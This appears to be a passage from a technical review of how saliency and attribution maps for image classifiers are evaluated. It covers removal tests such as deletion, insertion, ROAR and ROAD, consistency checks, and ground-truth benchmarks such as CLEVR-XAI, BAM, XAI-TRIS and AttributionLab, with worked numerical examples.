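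Researchers still mostly use the weight test to support a new method or to extend the test to a new kind of network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests to networks that locate objects as well as name them. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) reports that the rank correlation of its maps falls significantly as more of a ResNet-18 is randomised. It concludes that the method is sensitive to the network's parameters, which is as much as the test can show. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) finds a low correlation for HiT, a transformer-based image classifier, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". That does not follow, because a map of random numbers would also have a correlation close to zero.

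## Removing pixels to test a map

Removing the highlighted pixels and running the network again tests more directly whether those pixels matter to the network. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this by hand when they cut the source tag out of horse pictures. Removal tests automate this over thousands of images and summarize the results as one number per attribution method.

### Deletion and insertion curves

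The first such test, pixel flipping, arrived together with LRP. As *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) recounts, it altered the pixels of handwritten digits in order of relevance. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs:

1. Divide the image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and rank them by their scores in the map.
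2. Replace the top square with random colours and record the network's score for the class it had predicted.
3. Continue down the ranking, leaving the earlier squares replaced, until 100 squares (15.7 percent of the image) are gone.
4. Average the drop from the original score over all the steps, and then over all the images.

The result is the area over the perturbation curve. For one image and L replaced squares, it is

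AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ_k ( f(x) − f(x after k replacements) ), with k running from 0 to L

A good map ranks the important squares first, so removing squares in that order lowers the score early and gives a large AOPC. On 5,040 images from each of three collections, LRP had a larger AOPC than both the gradient and deconvolution, an older backward method. On one collection, the gradient did worse than a random order. Several of the researchers who ran this comparison had also introduced LRP.

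In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed deletion and insertion, two tests that many later papers use. Deletion sets the highest-scoring pixels to zero a few at a time until the image is black, and plots the class probability against the fraction of pixels removed. The score is the area under the curve, and lower is better. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

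The two backgrounds were chosen for practical reasons. If pixels reappear on a plain canvas and happen to form an oval, the classifier may label it a balloon. A blurred canvas makes this less likely. But blurring does not work for deletion, because a good classifier can infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

On the classifier ResNet-50, RISE, the method introduced with the deletion and insertion tests, scored 0.108 on deletion (lower is better) and 0.727 on insertion (higher is better), against 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. RISE covers the image with thousands of random masks and averages them, weighting each mask by the probability the classifier gives the class for the masked image. The tests use nearly the same measurement, so its good scores are unsurprising.

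### Only the order counts

The two-pixel network, with h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and f = h1 − h2, has a logit of 2 at (2, 1). Removing x1 lowers the logit to 1, and removing x2 or both pixels lowers it to 0. A deletion curve that starts with x2 therefore runs 2, 0, 0, and one that starts with x1 runs 2, 1, 0. The table gives the areas under the deletion and insertion curves, with straight lines between points. Insertion starts from a black image.

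| Map | Scores for (x1, x2) | First pixel | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LRP-0, integrated gradients | (0, 2) | x2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley value | (0.5, 1.5) | x2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| LRP-γ with γ = 0.25 | (0.61, 1.39) | x2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| LRP-γ with γ = 1 | (1.07, 0.93) | x1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| z+ rule | (1.33, 0.67) | x1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Arbitrary scores | (−98, 100) | x2 | 0.5 | 1 |

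All of these maps conserve the logit, but each gets either the best or the worst possible result. The arbitrary map gets the best result because it happens to rank x2 first.

Multiplying every score by 1,000 turns (0, 2) into (0, 2000). The scores no longer sum to the logit, but their order and both areas stay the same. Rescaling can likewise make any map with a positive total sum to a positive logit without changing its result. So neither conservation nor a good removal score is evidence for the other. Samek and colleagues correctly pointed out that their test does not rely on conservation and so gives LRP no artificial advantage. For the same reason, LRP's good results do not support the claim that its scores are the right size.

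### Comparing sums with output changes

Ancona and colleagues proposed a property that does involve the sizes of the scores. A map satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every set of n pixels, the scores in the set add up to the drop in output when those pixels are removed:

Σ_{i in S} R_i = f(x) − f(x without S), for every set S of n pixels

Sensitivity-n requires the relevance of any n pixels to sum to the change in output when those pixels are removed. When n is the total number of pixels, this is completeness. When n is 1, each pixel's relevance must equal the change from removing it alone, which is what occlusion measures. No map of the two-pixel network satisfies both conditions, because the changes from removing each pixel alone do not add up to the change from removing both. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the five methods they analysed satisfies sensitivity-n for every n unless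 the model behaves linearly.

They therefore measured how closely each method satisfies it. For a given n, they drew 100 random sets of pixels from an image and computed the correlation between the summed scores and the drops in output, then averaged over about a thousand images. But multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves a correlation unchanged too. A correlation also needs several sets to compare, and only one set contains every pixel. So although the definition includes completeness as a special case, the measurement cannot detect whether a map conserves relevance.

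The methods had different strengths. Occlusion had the highest correlation for very small sets of pixels but got steadily worse as the sets grew, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT did better on large ones. In one picture of a zero, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty centre of the digit and occlusion did not. Removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels integrated gradients had overtaken occlusion. Ancona and colleagues suggest that when many pixels do the same job, the output barely changes until several of them are removed.

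### An image with holes is a strange image

An image with thousands of black pixels is unlike the whole photographs a network was trained on, and the network's output may fall for that reason alone. Nielsen and colleagues attribute this to the sharp contrasts that replaced pixels create, which the network has never learned to interpret.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53 percent. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed to name the object, and the original network failed mostly because the damaged images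 were unlike those it was trained on.

Hooker and colleagues' test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the top-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of pixels with the average colour, and trains networks from scratch on the altered images. A larger drop in accuracy means a better map. They applied the test to 18 versions of attribution methods and controls on three image collections, training five networks for each condition.

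The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients all did worse than removing pixels at random, on every dataset and at every percentage of pixels removed. They were also no better than an edge filter that didn't use the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both compute scores for 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squares of the scores, while VarGrad takes their variance.

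This counts against the idea that conservation makes a map faithful. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, whereas maps built from squares or variances have no particular relation to the logit. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found the same weakness on CIFAR-10 and concluded that satisfying axioms does not replace benchmarks. However, Hooker and colleagues did not test LRP. Part of the difference may also come from signs, because squaring ranks strongly negative pixels near the top. Even without averaging, squaring lifted all three basic methods slightly above random.

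### Retraining tests a different network

The obvious objection to ROAR is that it measures the accuracy of a different network from the one the maps describe. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR is more an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. If x1 is twice x2 in every image, the two-pixel network still needs x2, but a network retrained without x2 can output x1 with no loss of accuracy, so ROAR would treat x2 as unimportant.

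Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining changes the model. They argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been useless or redundant. They recommend testing the removal of several percentages of pixels to find the point where the last redundant copy disappears.

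They also defended retraining with artificial data, but the example is less clear than they suggest. Each data point had 16 inputs, given by

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

where the label depends only on whether z is positive, and η and ε are noise. Only the first four entries of a are non-zero, so only four inputs carry information about the label. Hooker and colleagues ranked the other twelve first, the worst possible ranking by their standard. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed those twelve, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, it did not fall until they reached the informative four.

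But the twelve removed inputs are suppressor variables. The original model used them to cancel the noise η, so removing them damaged it, while a retrained model can cancel the noise using the four remaining inputs. The ranking is not wrong about what the original model used, although it is wrong about the data, which is what Hooker and colleagues intended to test.

ROAR has a second weakness with photographs. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so a network can learn to fill in scattered gaps, but it cannot do this when a whole region is removed. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and found no loss of accuracy for integrated gradients or guided backpropagation until 70 percent of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth, did slightly better than the paper's own method. When the researchers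 smoothed their own maps, the difference disappeared. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR has a persistent bias towards blurry maps.

### Filling the holes better

A remedy that needs less computation is to make the damaged images look less strange. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) estimate each missing pixel from its neighbours and add a little noise. Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), then uses the original network without retraining.

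With this fill-in, retraining made little difference to how the attribution methods ranked. The rank correlation between the results with and without retraining was 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were. ROAD can therefore skip retraining, which saves computation and avoids the objection that retraining tests a different network. ROAD also makes it harder for a network to recognise an object from the shape of the hole. Such recognition could help to explain why some maps did worse than random under ROAR. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found that ROAD is also biased towards blurry maps.

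### Testing the tests

If removal tests measure faithfulness, they should at least give consistent answers. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed a way to check this from psychology. They treat each image as a judge who ranks the attribution methods, and measure how well the judges agree with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

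If a test compares two methods on 100 photographs and ranks the same method higher on all 100, α is 1. If it does so on 90 of them, α is about 0.64, on 75 about 0.25, and on 50 about 0. With 75, the averages would show a clear winner, but the test would be a poor guide to which map to trust for the next photograph. According to *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023), Tomsett and colleagues found significant inconsistencies in the rankings.

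*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) describes this kind of reliability as necessary for a valid test. It isn't sufficient, because a test that always ranked the blurriest map first would have an α of 1. Different tests should also agree with each other if they measure the same thing. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) uses the rank correlation between tests to identify which ones duplicate each other and which measure something different.

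Deletion and insertion can rank attribution methods in nearly opposite orders. Nielsen and colleagues applied both tests to six methods and three networks, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and replacing missing pixels with the average colour. The correlations between the two tests' rankings were −0.83, −0.89 and −0.71. Grad-CAM, which they computed at an unusually early layer, was worse than random on deletion but was the only method to beat random on insertion. Binder and colleagues had found a similar reversal between occlusion and randomisation.

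Nielsen and colleagues think the contradiction probably comes from the artificial pixels. It may, but two tests with perfect fill-in could also disagree. Let three pixels a, b and c all equal 1, and let the output be

f = 5·max(a, b) + 3·c

The best order for insertion is a, c, b, which raises the output from 0 to 5 and then to 8. No order is worse for deletion. Removing a changes nothing because b can replace it, so the output runs 8, 8, 5, 0. The best deletion orders start with c, the only pixel whose removal immediately lowers the output. One ranking cannot always serve both tests, because insertion finds pixels that are sufficient for a high score, while deletion finds pixels the network cannot do without.

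### A breast MRI study

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen examined these problems in a medical setting in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026). They trained a vision transformer to sort breast MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". A vision transformer divides an image into patches and lets each patch draw information from the others, in proportions called attention weights. They had 1,022 scans of single breasts and used 116 for testing. The classifier was only moderately accurate, at 57 percent, though it was better at recognising malignant cases.

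They tested seven attribution methods with four ways of removing patches. Three replace the patch with a constant: a "black" or "white" value, both outside the range of the test scans, or the lowest intensity in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, stops the rest of the network from using the patch. The table gives deletion scores for some of the attribution methods, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights and gradients across the layers. Grad-SAM and HiResCAM also use gradients.

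| Map | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, a random order did about as well as any of the maps, and its 95 percent confidence interval overlapped every method's. The patches were so far from normal that their position hardly mattered. With attention masking, the same maps were clearly better than random. A researcher who used only black patches could have concluded that none of the maps was any good.

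The best method also changed with the fill-in. Gradient Attention Rollout scored best with black patches, while Grad-CAM scored best with white ones and with the lowest intensity. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so the study does not establish that either method is better. The fill-in had little effect on the order in a larger experiment by Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*. Ten sets of maps ranked by deletion came out in the same order with black, grey and blurred fill-ins, except that two neighbours changed places.

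A second pitfall is comparing raw attention weights directly with Grad-CAM maps. This is unfair to the attention weights because they do not depend on the class being explained, while Grad-CAM maps do. Poolpol and colleagues made the class-dependent maps class-independent by averaging them over the three classes, which removed much of the lead that Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout had held. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's deletion score rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random, and Gradient Attention Rollout's rose to 0.409, about the same as the score for the last layer's raw attention weights.

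The study covers one task and one architecture. Poolpol and colleagues argue that the classifier's modest accuracy is not in itself a problem, because faithfulness concerns what a model does, not whether it is right. They observed that most of the class-specific maps marked the lesion in malignant cases, although their removal scores differed widely. A clinician looking at those maps would have had little reason to prefer one to another.

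### When the score becomes the target

Deletion and insertion each produce a number, so a network can be trained to optimise them, as Schinagl and colleagues did in April 2026. Their explainer, a network separate from the classifier, takes an image and a class and outputs a map. During training, they average the map over the squares of a grid, rank the squares, blank out the top-ranked ones, and run the classifier on the damaged image. They then adjust the explainer to make the deletion area smaller and the insertion area larger, keeping the classifier fixed.

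A ranking changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Schinagl and colleagues replace it with a soft version in which a square of pixels can be partly among the top k. They rank squares instead of single pixels because at the pixel level the explainer could learn to exploit weaknesses of the classifier. For the same reason, they vary the size and position of the grid and penalise isolated high scores.

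On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the trained explainer scored 0.138 on deletion and 0.611 on insertion, compared with 0.186 and 0.554 for integrated gradients. Three further rounds of optimisation on each test image improved its scores to about 0.12 and 0.65. Because the explainer was optimised for the test, these good scores show that the optimisation worked, and they mean something different from good scores for a method that never used the test. The map gives a near-optimal order for blanking out squares. That order reflects the classifier's real behaviour, but this includes its reactions to blank squares. Schinagl and colleagues themselves call the scores proxies with known shortcomings, such as sensitivity to the fill-in.

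The explainer came first of four methods on ROAD and second on a measure that also accounts for the sizes of the scores. It also came second at outlining the objects in photographs, which tests plausibility. The first two checks are removal tests as well, so they cannot rule out a flaw that all removal tests share.

In a transfer experiment, Schinagl and colleagues took an explainer trained for one vision transformer and used its maps to explain a second, which processes the image in smaller patches. The difference between the insertion and deletion scores was 0.650, compared with 0.715 for an explainer trained on the second network. A rival method that searches for the best order for each image, using the second network, scored 0.624. Schinagl and colleagues suggest that networks which classify correctly tend to rely on similar parts of the object. That is plausible, but it also means that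 a map can get an excellent removal score without containing any information about the network it is supposed to explain.

This matters when a network has learned something unusual. Schinagl and colleagues retrained the classifier on photographs in which a small white circle marked every picture of sunglasses, until it recognised all the sunglasses that had the circle. The explainer, trained on the original classifier, still highlighted the usual features of sunglasses. It receives only the image and the class, so its map would stay the same even if someone replaced all of the classifier's weights with random numbers. The map shifted towards the circle only when they optimised the explainer again on the test image, using the retrained classifier.

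## Tests with a known answer

Schinagl and colleagues knew how their retrained classifier recognised sunglasses because they had themselves added the white circle to the pictures. Several benchmarks extend this idea. Their designers arrange the images or the network so that they know in advance where the scores should fall in a correct map.

These tests differ in how much researchers know about what the network uses. With annotated images, they know where the object is, but not whether the network relies on it. If they plant a feature so that only one part of the image predicts the label, an accurate network must use something in that part, though perhaps not all of it. If they set the network's weights by hand, they know how every pixel enters the output, but the network may not behave like any trained network.

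### Outlines as a substitute for the answer

Localisation scores, such as the pointing game and the share of relevance inside a bounding box, compare a map with a box or outline around an object. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) points out that annotations record where the target is, while the evidence a network relies on is internal and may lie elsewhere. If a network relied on the source tag in a horse picture, a map that correctly marked the tag would get a poor localisation score.

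These scores also depend on a map's resolution. Class activation maps have one value per cell of a coarse grid, so they cannot show anything smaller than a cell. When the researchers combined maps from layers with coarser and finer grids, pointing-game accuracy rose by 21 points for the smallest objects but by only 1 point for the largest. A map can therefore miss a small tumour because its grid is too coarse, even if the method weights the evidence correctly.

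### CLEVR-XAI

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, tried to make outlines more trustworthy by controlling the pictures. (Samek also helped introduce LRP.) They used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of simple solid shapes on a plain grey surface. The network receives a picture and a question, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of, and chooses one of 28 answers. Different questions about the same picture can make different objects relevant, so a map cannot succeed by always marking the most prominent object.

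The benchmark has 10,000 pictures, each with 3 to 10 objects, along with 39,761 simple questions, each about one object, and 100,000 complex questions that can involve counting, comparison or position. For a simple question, the correct region, or mask, is the outline of that object. For a complex question such as how many objects stand to the left of the grey cube, the cube is clearly relevant, but it is debatable whether the counted objects are too. Arras and colleagues therefore made three masks for each complex question. The narrowest contains only the objects that the question singles out, and the widest contains every object selected at any step towards the answer.

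They scored the maps in two ways:

mass accuracy = relevance inside the mask / relevance in the whole image

rank accuracy = share of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask

Both need one non-negative score per pixel, but most methods produce three signed scores, one for each colour channel. The researchers tried ten ways of combining them and reported the best for each method. For mass accuracy, the best way usually involved squaring the scores, which can change the result. If ten pixels inside the mask score 3 each and ten outside score 1 each, the mask contains 75 percent of the relevance before squaring and 90 percent after. Squared scores also no longer sum to the logit. The benchmark therefore tests the location of the relevance, but not its size or sign.

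A trained relation network, which compares parts of a picture in pairs, answered 98.2 percent of the simple questions correctly. The table shows the average mass accuracy of several methods on the questions the network got right.

| Map | All objects | Objects larger than 1,000 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LRP (z+ rule, with the zᴮ rule at the input) | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| z+ rule in every layer | 0.80 | 0.88 |
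| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Gradient×input | 0.43 | 0.77 |

This result supports LRP with the z+ rule, but it doesn't support conservation. LRP-ε in every layer also conserves relevance, apart from what ε and the biases absorb, and it did very poorly. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness with any baseline, yet its mass accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.27 when the researchers changed the baseline from the average colour of the training images to black.

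The comparison also favors methods with many settings. Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings by its score on the benchmark, and LRP had many combinations of rules to choose from. SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower with the settings its inventors recommend. Someone explaining a real network has no masks, so they cannot choose settings this way.

There is reasonable evidence that the network relies on the object in question, and so that the outlines are in the right place. The background cannot help the network, because the surface is the same in every picture. The researchers also repeated the comparison with questions about colour, since only the object itself shows its colour. The mass accuracy of the three best methods rose by at most 0.02, which suggests that the network looks at the object for other questions too.

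### The right object for any answer

The z+ rule's success was surprising, because Sixt and colleagues had found that its maps hardly depend on a network's later layers. Arras and colleagues suggested that this might matter mainly in networks with very many layers. Sixt and Landgraf tested this by training a relation network of the same design, which reached 93.47 percent accuracy on CLEVR. They then compared 1,000 z+ maps for the correct answer with maps for a wrong answer of the same kind, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", and with maps for a different question.

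The map for the wrong answer looked the same as the map for the correct one, but changing the question made the map highlight other regions. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, changing the question produced about ten times as many pixels with a difference close to 1 as changing the answer did.

They trace this to how the network takes in the question. Its convolutional layers reduce the picture to an 8-by-8 grid. The network then forms all 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of grid locations and attaches the question embedding, a list of numbers representing the question, to each pair. Because the network learns to process pictures and questions together, the neurons that receive these pairs respond more strongly where the picture matches the question. Information about the question therefore reaches the map through the neurons' activity, even though the rule does not account for how later layers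 turn that activity into an answer.

A network with two locations is enough to reproduce the effect. Let x1 and x2 be 1 if there is an object at locations 1 and 2, and let q1 and q2 be 1 if the question refers to that location:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + q1 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x2 + q2 − 1)

If both objects are present and the question is about the first, h1 is 1 and h2 is 0. A neuron that is off receives no relevance, so any relevance that reaches the picture goes to the first object. This is true for every answer, whatever the output weights of h1 and h2. If the question is about the second object, the relevance goes to that object instead.

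Such a map correctly shows that the question directed the network to the right object, but not why the network answered "sphere" instead of "cube". A good map for "cube" might also mark the sphere, because the evidence against a cube is there, but it would need negative scores or a different pattern within the object. The z+ rule gives no negative scores for a positive logit. The benchmark cannot detect this problem because its mask depends on the question, not the answer. Sixt and Landgraf note that someone could alter the network to answer "sphere" instead of "cube" and the map would not reflect the change.

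### Pasted objects

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) built a benchmark, known as BAM, from pictures that each have two correct labels. They pasted cut-out objects, such as dogs and backpacks, into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each of the ten objects appears in 1,000 pictures of each of the ten scenes. They trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene.

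They checked that each network relied on what it was supposed to. Without the pasted objects, the scene network's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0 to 95.5 percent, while the object network's fell from 91.1 to 9.7 percent, about chance level. When they replaced the scenes with grey, the object network reached 93.1 percent and the scene network 9.8 percent. A dog is therefore much more important to the object network than to the scene network, and a good method should give it a higher score for the object network. This comparison doesn't require knowing what the dog's exact score should be.

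The benchmark has three measures:

- Model contrast is the average score of the object's pixels in the object network minus their average score in the scene network.
- Input dependence is the percentage of pictures in which the scene network's map gives the pasted object a lower score than the background it covers.
- Input independence uses a dog whose pixels the researchers adjusted until adding it left all the logits almost unchanged. It is the percentage of pictures in which adding this dog changes the region's average score by less than 10 percent.

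Grad-CAM had the highest contrast of the pixel maps. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient also gave the fewest false positives on the other two measures, though the plain gradient had low contrast. In more than 80 percent of the pictures, most of the other methods gave the region a much higher score once it contained the adjusted dog. Integrated gradients was among the methods that visibly highlighted the dog.

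Completeness does not prevent this. If the logit and baseline stay the same, the scores' total must too, but the dog's pixels can gain what other pixels lose. The measure can also penalise a correct map, because Yang and Kim kept only positive scores. Suppose two pixels in the region enter the logit as x1 − x2. Raising both from 1 to 4 leaves the logit unchanged but changes their gradient×input scores from (1, −1) to (4, −4). These scores are correct for a linear model, yet the sum of the positive scores quadruples.

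### Labels by coin flip

A planted feature provides a known answer only if the network needs it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, examined an earlier dataset of dogs and birds in which the background matched the label perfectly. A network trained on these pictures could reach high accuracy from the animal alone, the background alone, or both, so the dataset's designers were not justified in assuming that the correct map marks only the background.

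They raise a similar objection to BAM. In one of its experiments, a dog appears in every bamboo forest and in no other scene, but the network could still recognise the forest by its bamboo. Yang and Kim had found that removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97 to 78 percent, so the network used the dog but did not need it for most of the pictures.

Zhou and colleagues make the planted feature indispensable by first removing the value of every other clue. They took photographs of two similar bird species, assigned new labels by coin flip, and altered part of every image with a positive label. The alteration was a watermark, blur, pixel noise, or a change in brightness or hue. More generally, if each image keeps its original label with probability r and gets the other label otherwise, a network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most

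max(r, 1 − r)

With a coin flip, r is 0.5 and the limit is 50 percent. A network that guessed would have less than a 1 in 10⁴³ chance of getting 95 percent of 200 test images right, so a network that reaches this accuracy must use the alteration.

If an image has no watermark, the correct region still includes the place where one would appear, because the network can base the negative label on the watermark's absence. BAM and the dog-and-bird dataset did not always account for this.

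Researchers trained 100 networks, and 70 percent of them exceeded 95 percent accuracy. In those networks, almost all of the absolute scores should fall in the correct region. They tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69 percent of the scores in the region. The region covered 40 percent of the image on average, so a uniform map would have placed 40 percent there. The methods were often better at detecting a watermark than its absence.

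A further experiment tracked the scores during training. As a network's accuracy rises, it must rely more on the alteration, so the alteration's share of the scores should rise too. It did so consistently only for SHAP on watermarks. Another experiment varied how visible the watermarks were. SHAP gave more visible watermarks a larger share, while the other methods showed no consistent trend. SHAP's trend limits its use for finding unknown shortcuts, because people need the most help with artefacts they would not notice themselves.

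The requirement that all scores fall inside the region is questionable for some alterations. To tell a brightened patch from a bright photograph, a network may compare the patch with the rest of the picture. The pixels outside the patch then act as suppressors, and a map of what the network computes should give them scores. This might explain part of the shortfall, but it is a less plausible explanation for missing an absent watermark.

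Zhou and colleagues also varied r, so that the birds themselves became partly informative again. They used the Shapley value to divide the network's gain in accuracy over guessing between the altered region and the rest of the image. Take r = 0.8 and a perfect classifier. Accuracy is 0.5 with no information, 1 with the altered region, at most 0.8 with the rest, and 1 with both. If the rest achieves its maximum of 0.8, the values are

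altered region: ½ · [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.35

rest of the image: ½ · [(0.8 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.15

The altered region should therefore have at least 0.35/0.5 = 70 percent of the total. As r rose, SHAP's scores declined as expected for watermarks, but not for the other alterations. The researchers find this mismatch concerning because SHAP approximates Shapley values. But SHAP divides the output for a single image, while their calculation divides accuracy over a whole dataset, so the mismatch doesn't prove that SHAP violates its own axioms.

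### Images with planted suppressors

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built suppressors into their images deliberately. Most of their images, which are 64 pixels high and wide, follow the formula

image = α · shape + (1 − α) · background

where the shape is a T or an L made of four blocks, and α controls how clearly it stands out. The background is random noise, smoothed noise, or a photograph. Neighbouring pixels in smoothed noise have similar values, so a network can estimate the noise underneath the shape from the pixels beside it and subtract it. Those pixels are suppressors, and the benchmark counts any score they receive as a false positive, in line with Haufe and colleagues' view.

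In the first two of the four tasks, the shapes have fixed positions, and the network has to tell the T from the L. The shape is added to the background in one of these tasks and multiplied with it in the other. In the third task, the shapes move and rotate at random. In the fourth, every image contains both shapes, each lighter or darker than the background, and the label depends on whether the two match.

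Clark and colleagues tested sixteen methods, including LRP, integrated gradients and SHAP, on three kinds of network. They compared the methods with four maps that do not use the network: random numbers, the image itself, and the outputs of two edge filters. No method was best overall, and smoothed noise usually lowered the scores. With smoothed noise, one edge filter beat nearly every method on the moving shapes and on the matching task. The researchers caution that the moving shapes stood out unusually clearly, which probably helped the filter. They also found that networks with similar accuracy could produce maps of very different quality.

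PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well when the shapes had fixed positions but worse when they moved. This makes sense for methods that learn one pattern per neuron from many images.

The correct answer is hard to define for the matching task. Each shape is lighter half the time under both labels, so no single pixel depends statistically on the label. Under the strict form of the statistical association property, no pixel should receive a score. Clark and colleagues avoid this by also counting features connected to the label by construction. But the pixels of the T are informative only together with those of the L, just as a suppressor is informative only together with the signal whose noise it removes. Both are independent of the label, so that criterion can't be used to tell them apart, and the benchmark's answer depends partly on its designers' choice.

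Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, used three of the four tasks to test a new method, PatternLocal. It first approximates the network near one image by a linear model with weights w, for example with LIME. It then measures how each input x_j varies with this model's output across the training images, giving more weight to those near the image:

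a_j = cov(x_j, w·x) / var(w·x)

Apart from a small term that stabilises the calculation, this is Kindermans and colleagues' pattern, computed for a neighbourhood instead of the whole dataset. An example with two signals, s1 and s2, and a noise term d shows how it works:

x1 = s1 + d

x2 = s2 − d

x3 = d

The label depends on whether s1·s2 is positive, so the best classifier computes (x1 − x3)·(x2 + x3). Its gradient always satisfies w1 − w2 + w3 = 0, but w3 itself is usually not zero, so a gradient map gives the suppressor x3 a score. The covariance between x3 and w·x is var(d)·(w1 − w2 + w3), which is zero, so PatternLocal gives x3 nothing. (This is exact only if favouring nearby images leaves the correlations between the inputs unchanged, which a narrow neighbourhood would not do.)

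The comparison included LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP, a gradient-based method related to SHAP. PatternLocal clearly beat them on the moving shapes and on the matching task. But the edge filters equalled or beat it when the moving shapes were on smoothed noise. The researchers used the correct answers to choose every method's settings, though on different images from those in the final test. PatternLocal also needs training images that line up with one another, as brain scans do, unlike ordinary photographs.

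### A network with weights set by hand

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) object in *AttributionLab* that planting features in the data does not determine which of them a trained network will use. They trained a network on images in which objects in the centre and at the edge both indicated the label. It reached 100 percent accuracy on the training images using only the objects at the edge. A faithful map of this network would assign no relevance to the centre, and a test that expected relevance there would score it lower. Coin-flip labels ensure that an accurate network uses the planted region, but the network could still rely on only a few of the pixels there.

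They therefore set the weights themselves. In their main example, the network identifies the most common colour among several patches on a dark grey background, by counting the pixels of each colour. Its basic component checks whether a colour value x equals a particular whole number N:

above_i(x) = ReLU( ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1) )

equals_N(x) = ReLU( above_(N−1)(x) − above_N(x) )

For whole numbers, above_i is 1 if x is greater than i, and 0 otherwise. Let N be 5. If x is 5, above_4 is 1 and above_5 is 0, so equals_5 is 1. If x is 6, both are 1 and equals_5 is 0. A pixel has the colour (R, G, B) if all three of its values match:

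match = ReLU( equals_R + equals_G + equals_B − 2 )

Convolutional layers then add up the matches to give one logit per colour. Every pixel of the target colour adds the same amount to that colour's logit, so these pixels should all get the same score. The scores in this test are for the probability, so pixels of the other patch colours should get negative scores and the background should get zero. One of the networks has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, roughly the scale of a small image classifier.

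Zhang and colleagues measured what share of a map's absolute scores lay on the correct pixels, and how fully the map covered those pixels. They combined the two measures into an F1-score, where 1 is perfect, and set the pass mark at 0.5. A method that fails on one network cannot be faithful for networks in general, but one that passes may still fail on other networks.

Most of the methods passed only under certain conditions:

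- Integrated gradients and occlusion passed with the true background colour as the baseline and failed with black.
- DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, passed when the test ignored signs. It failed when the test considered positive or negative scores separately, because it gave both signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour.
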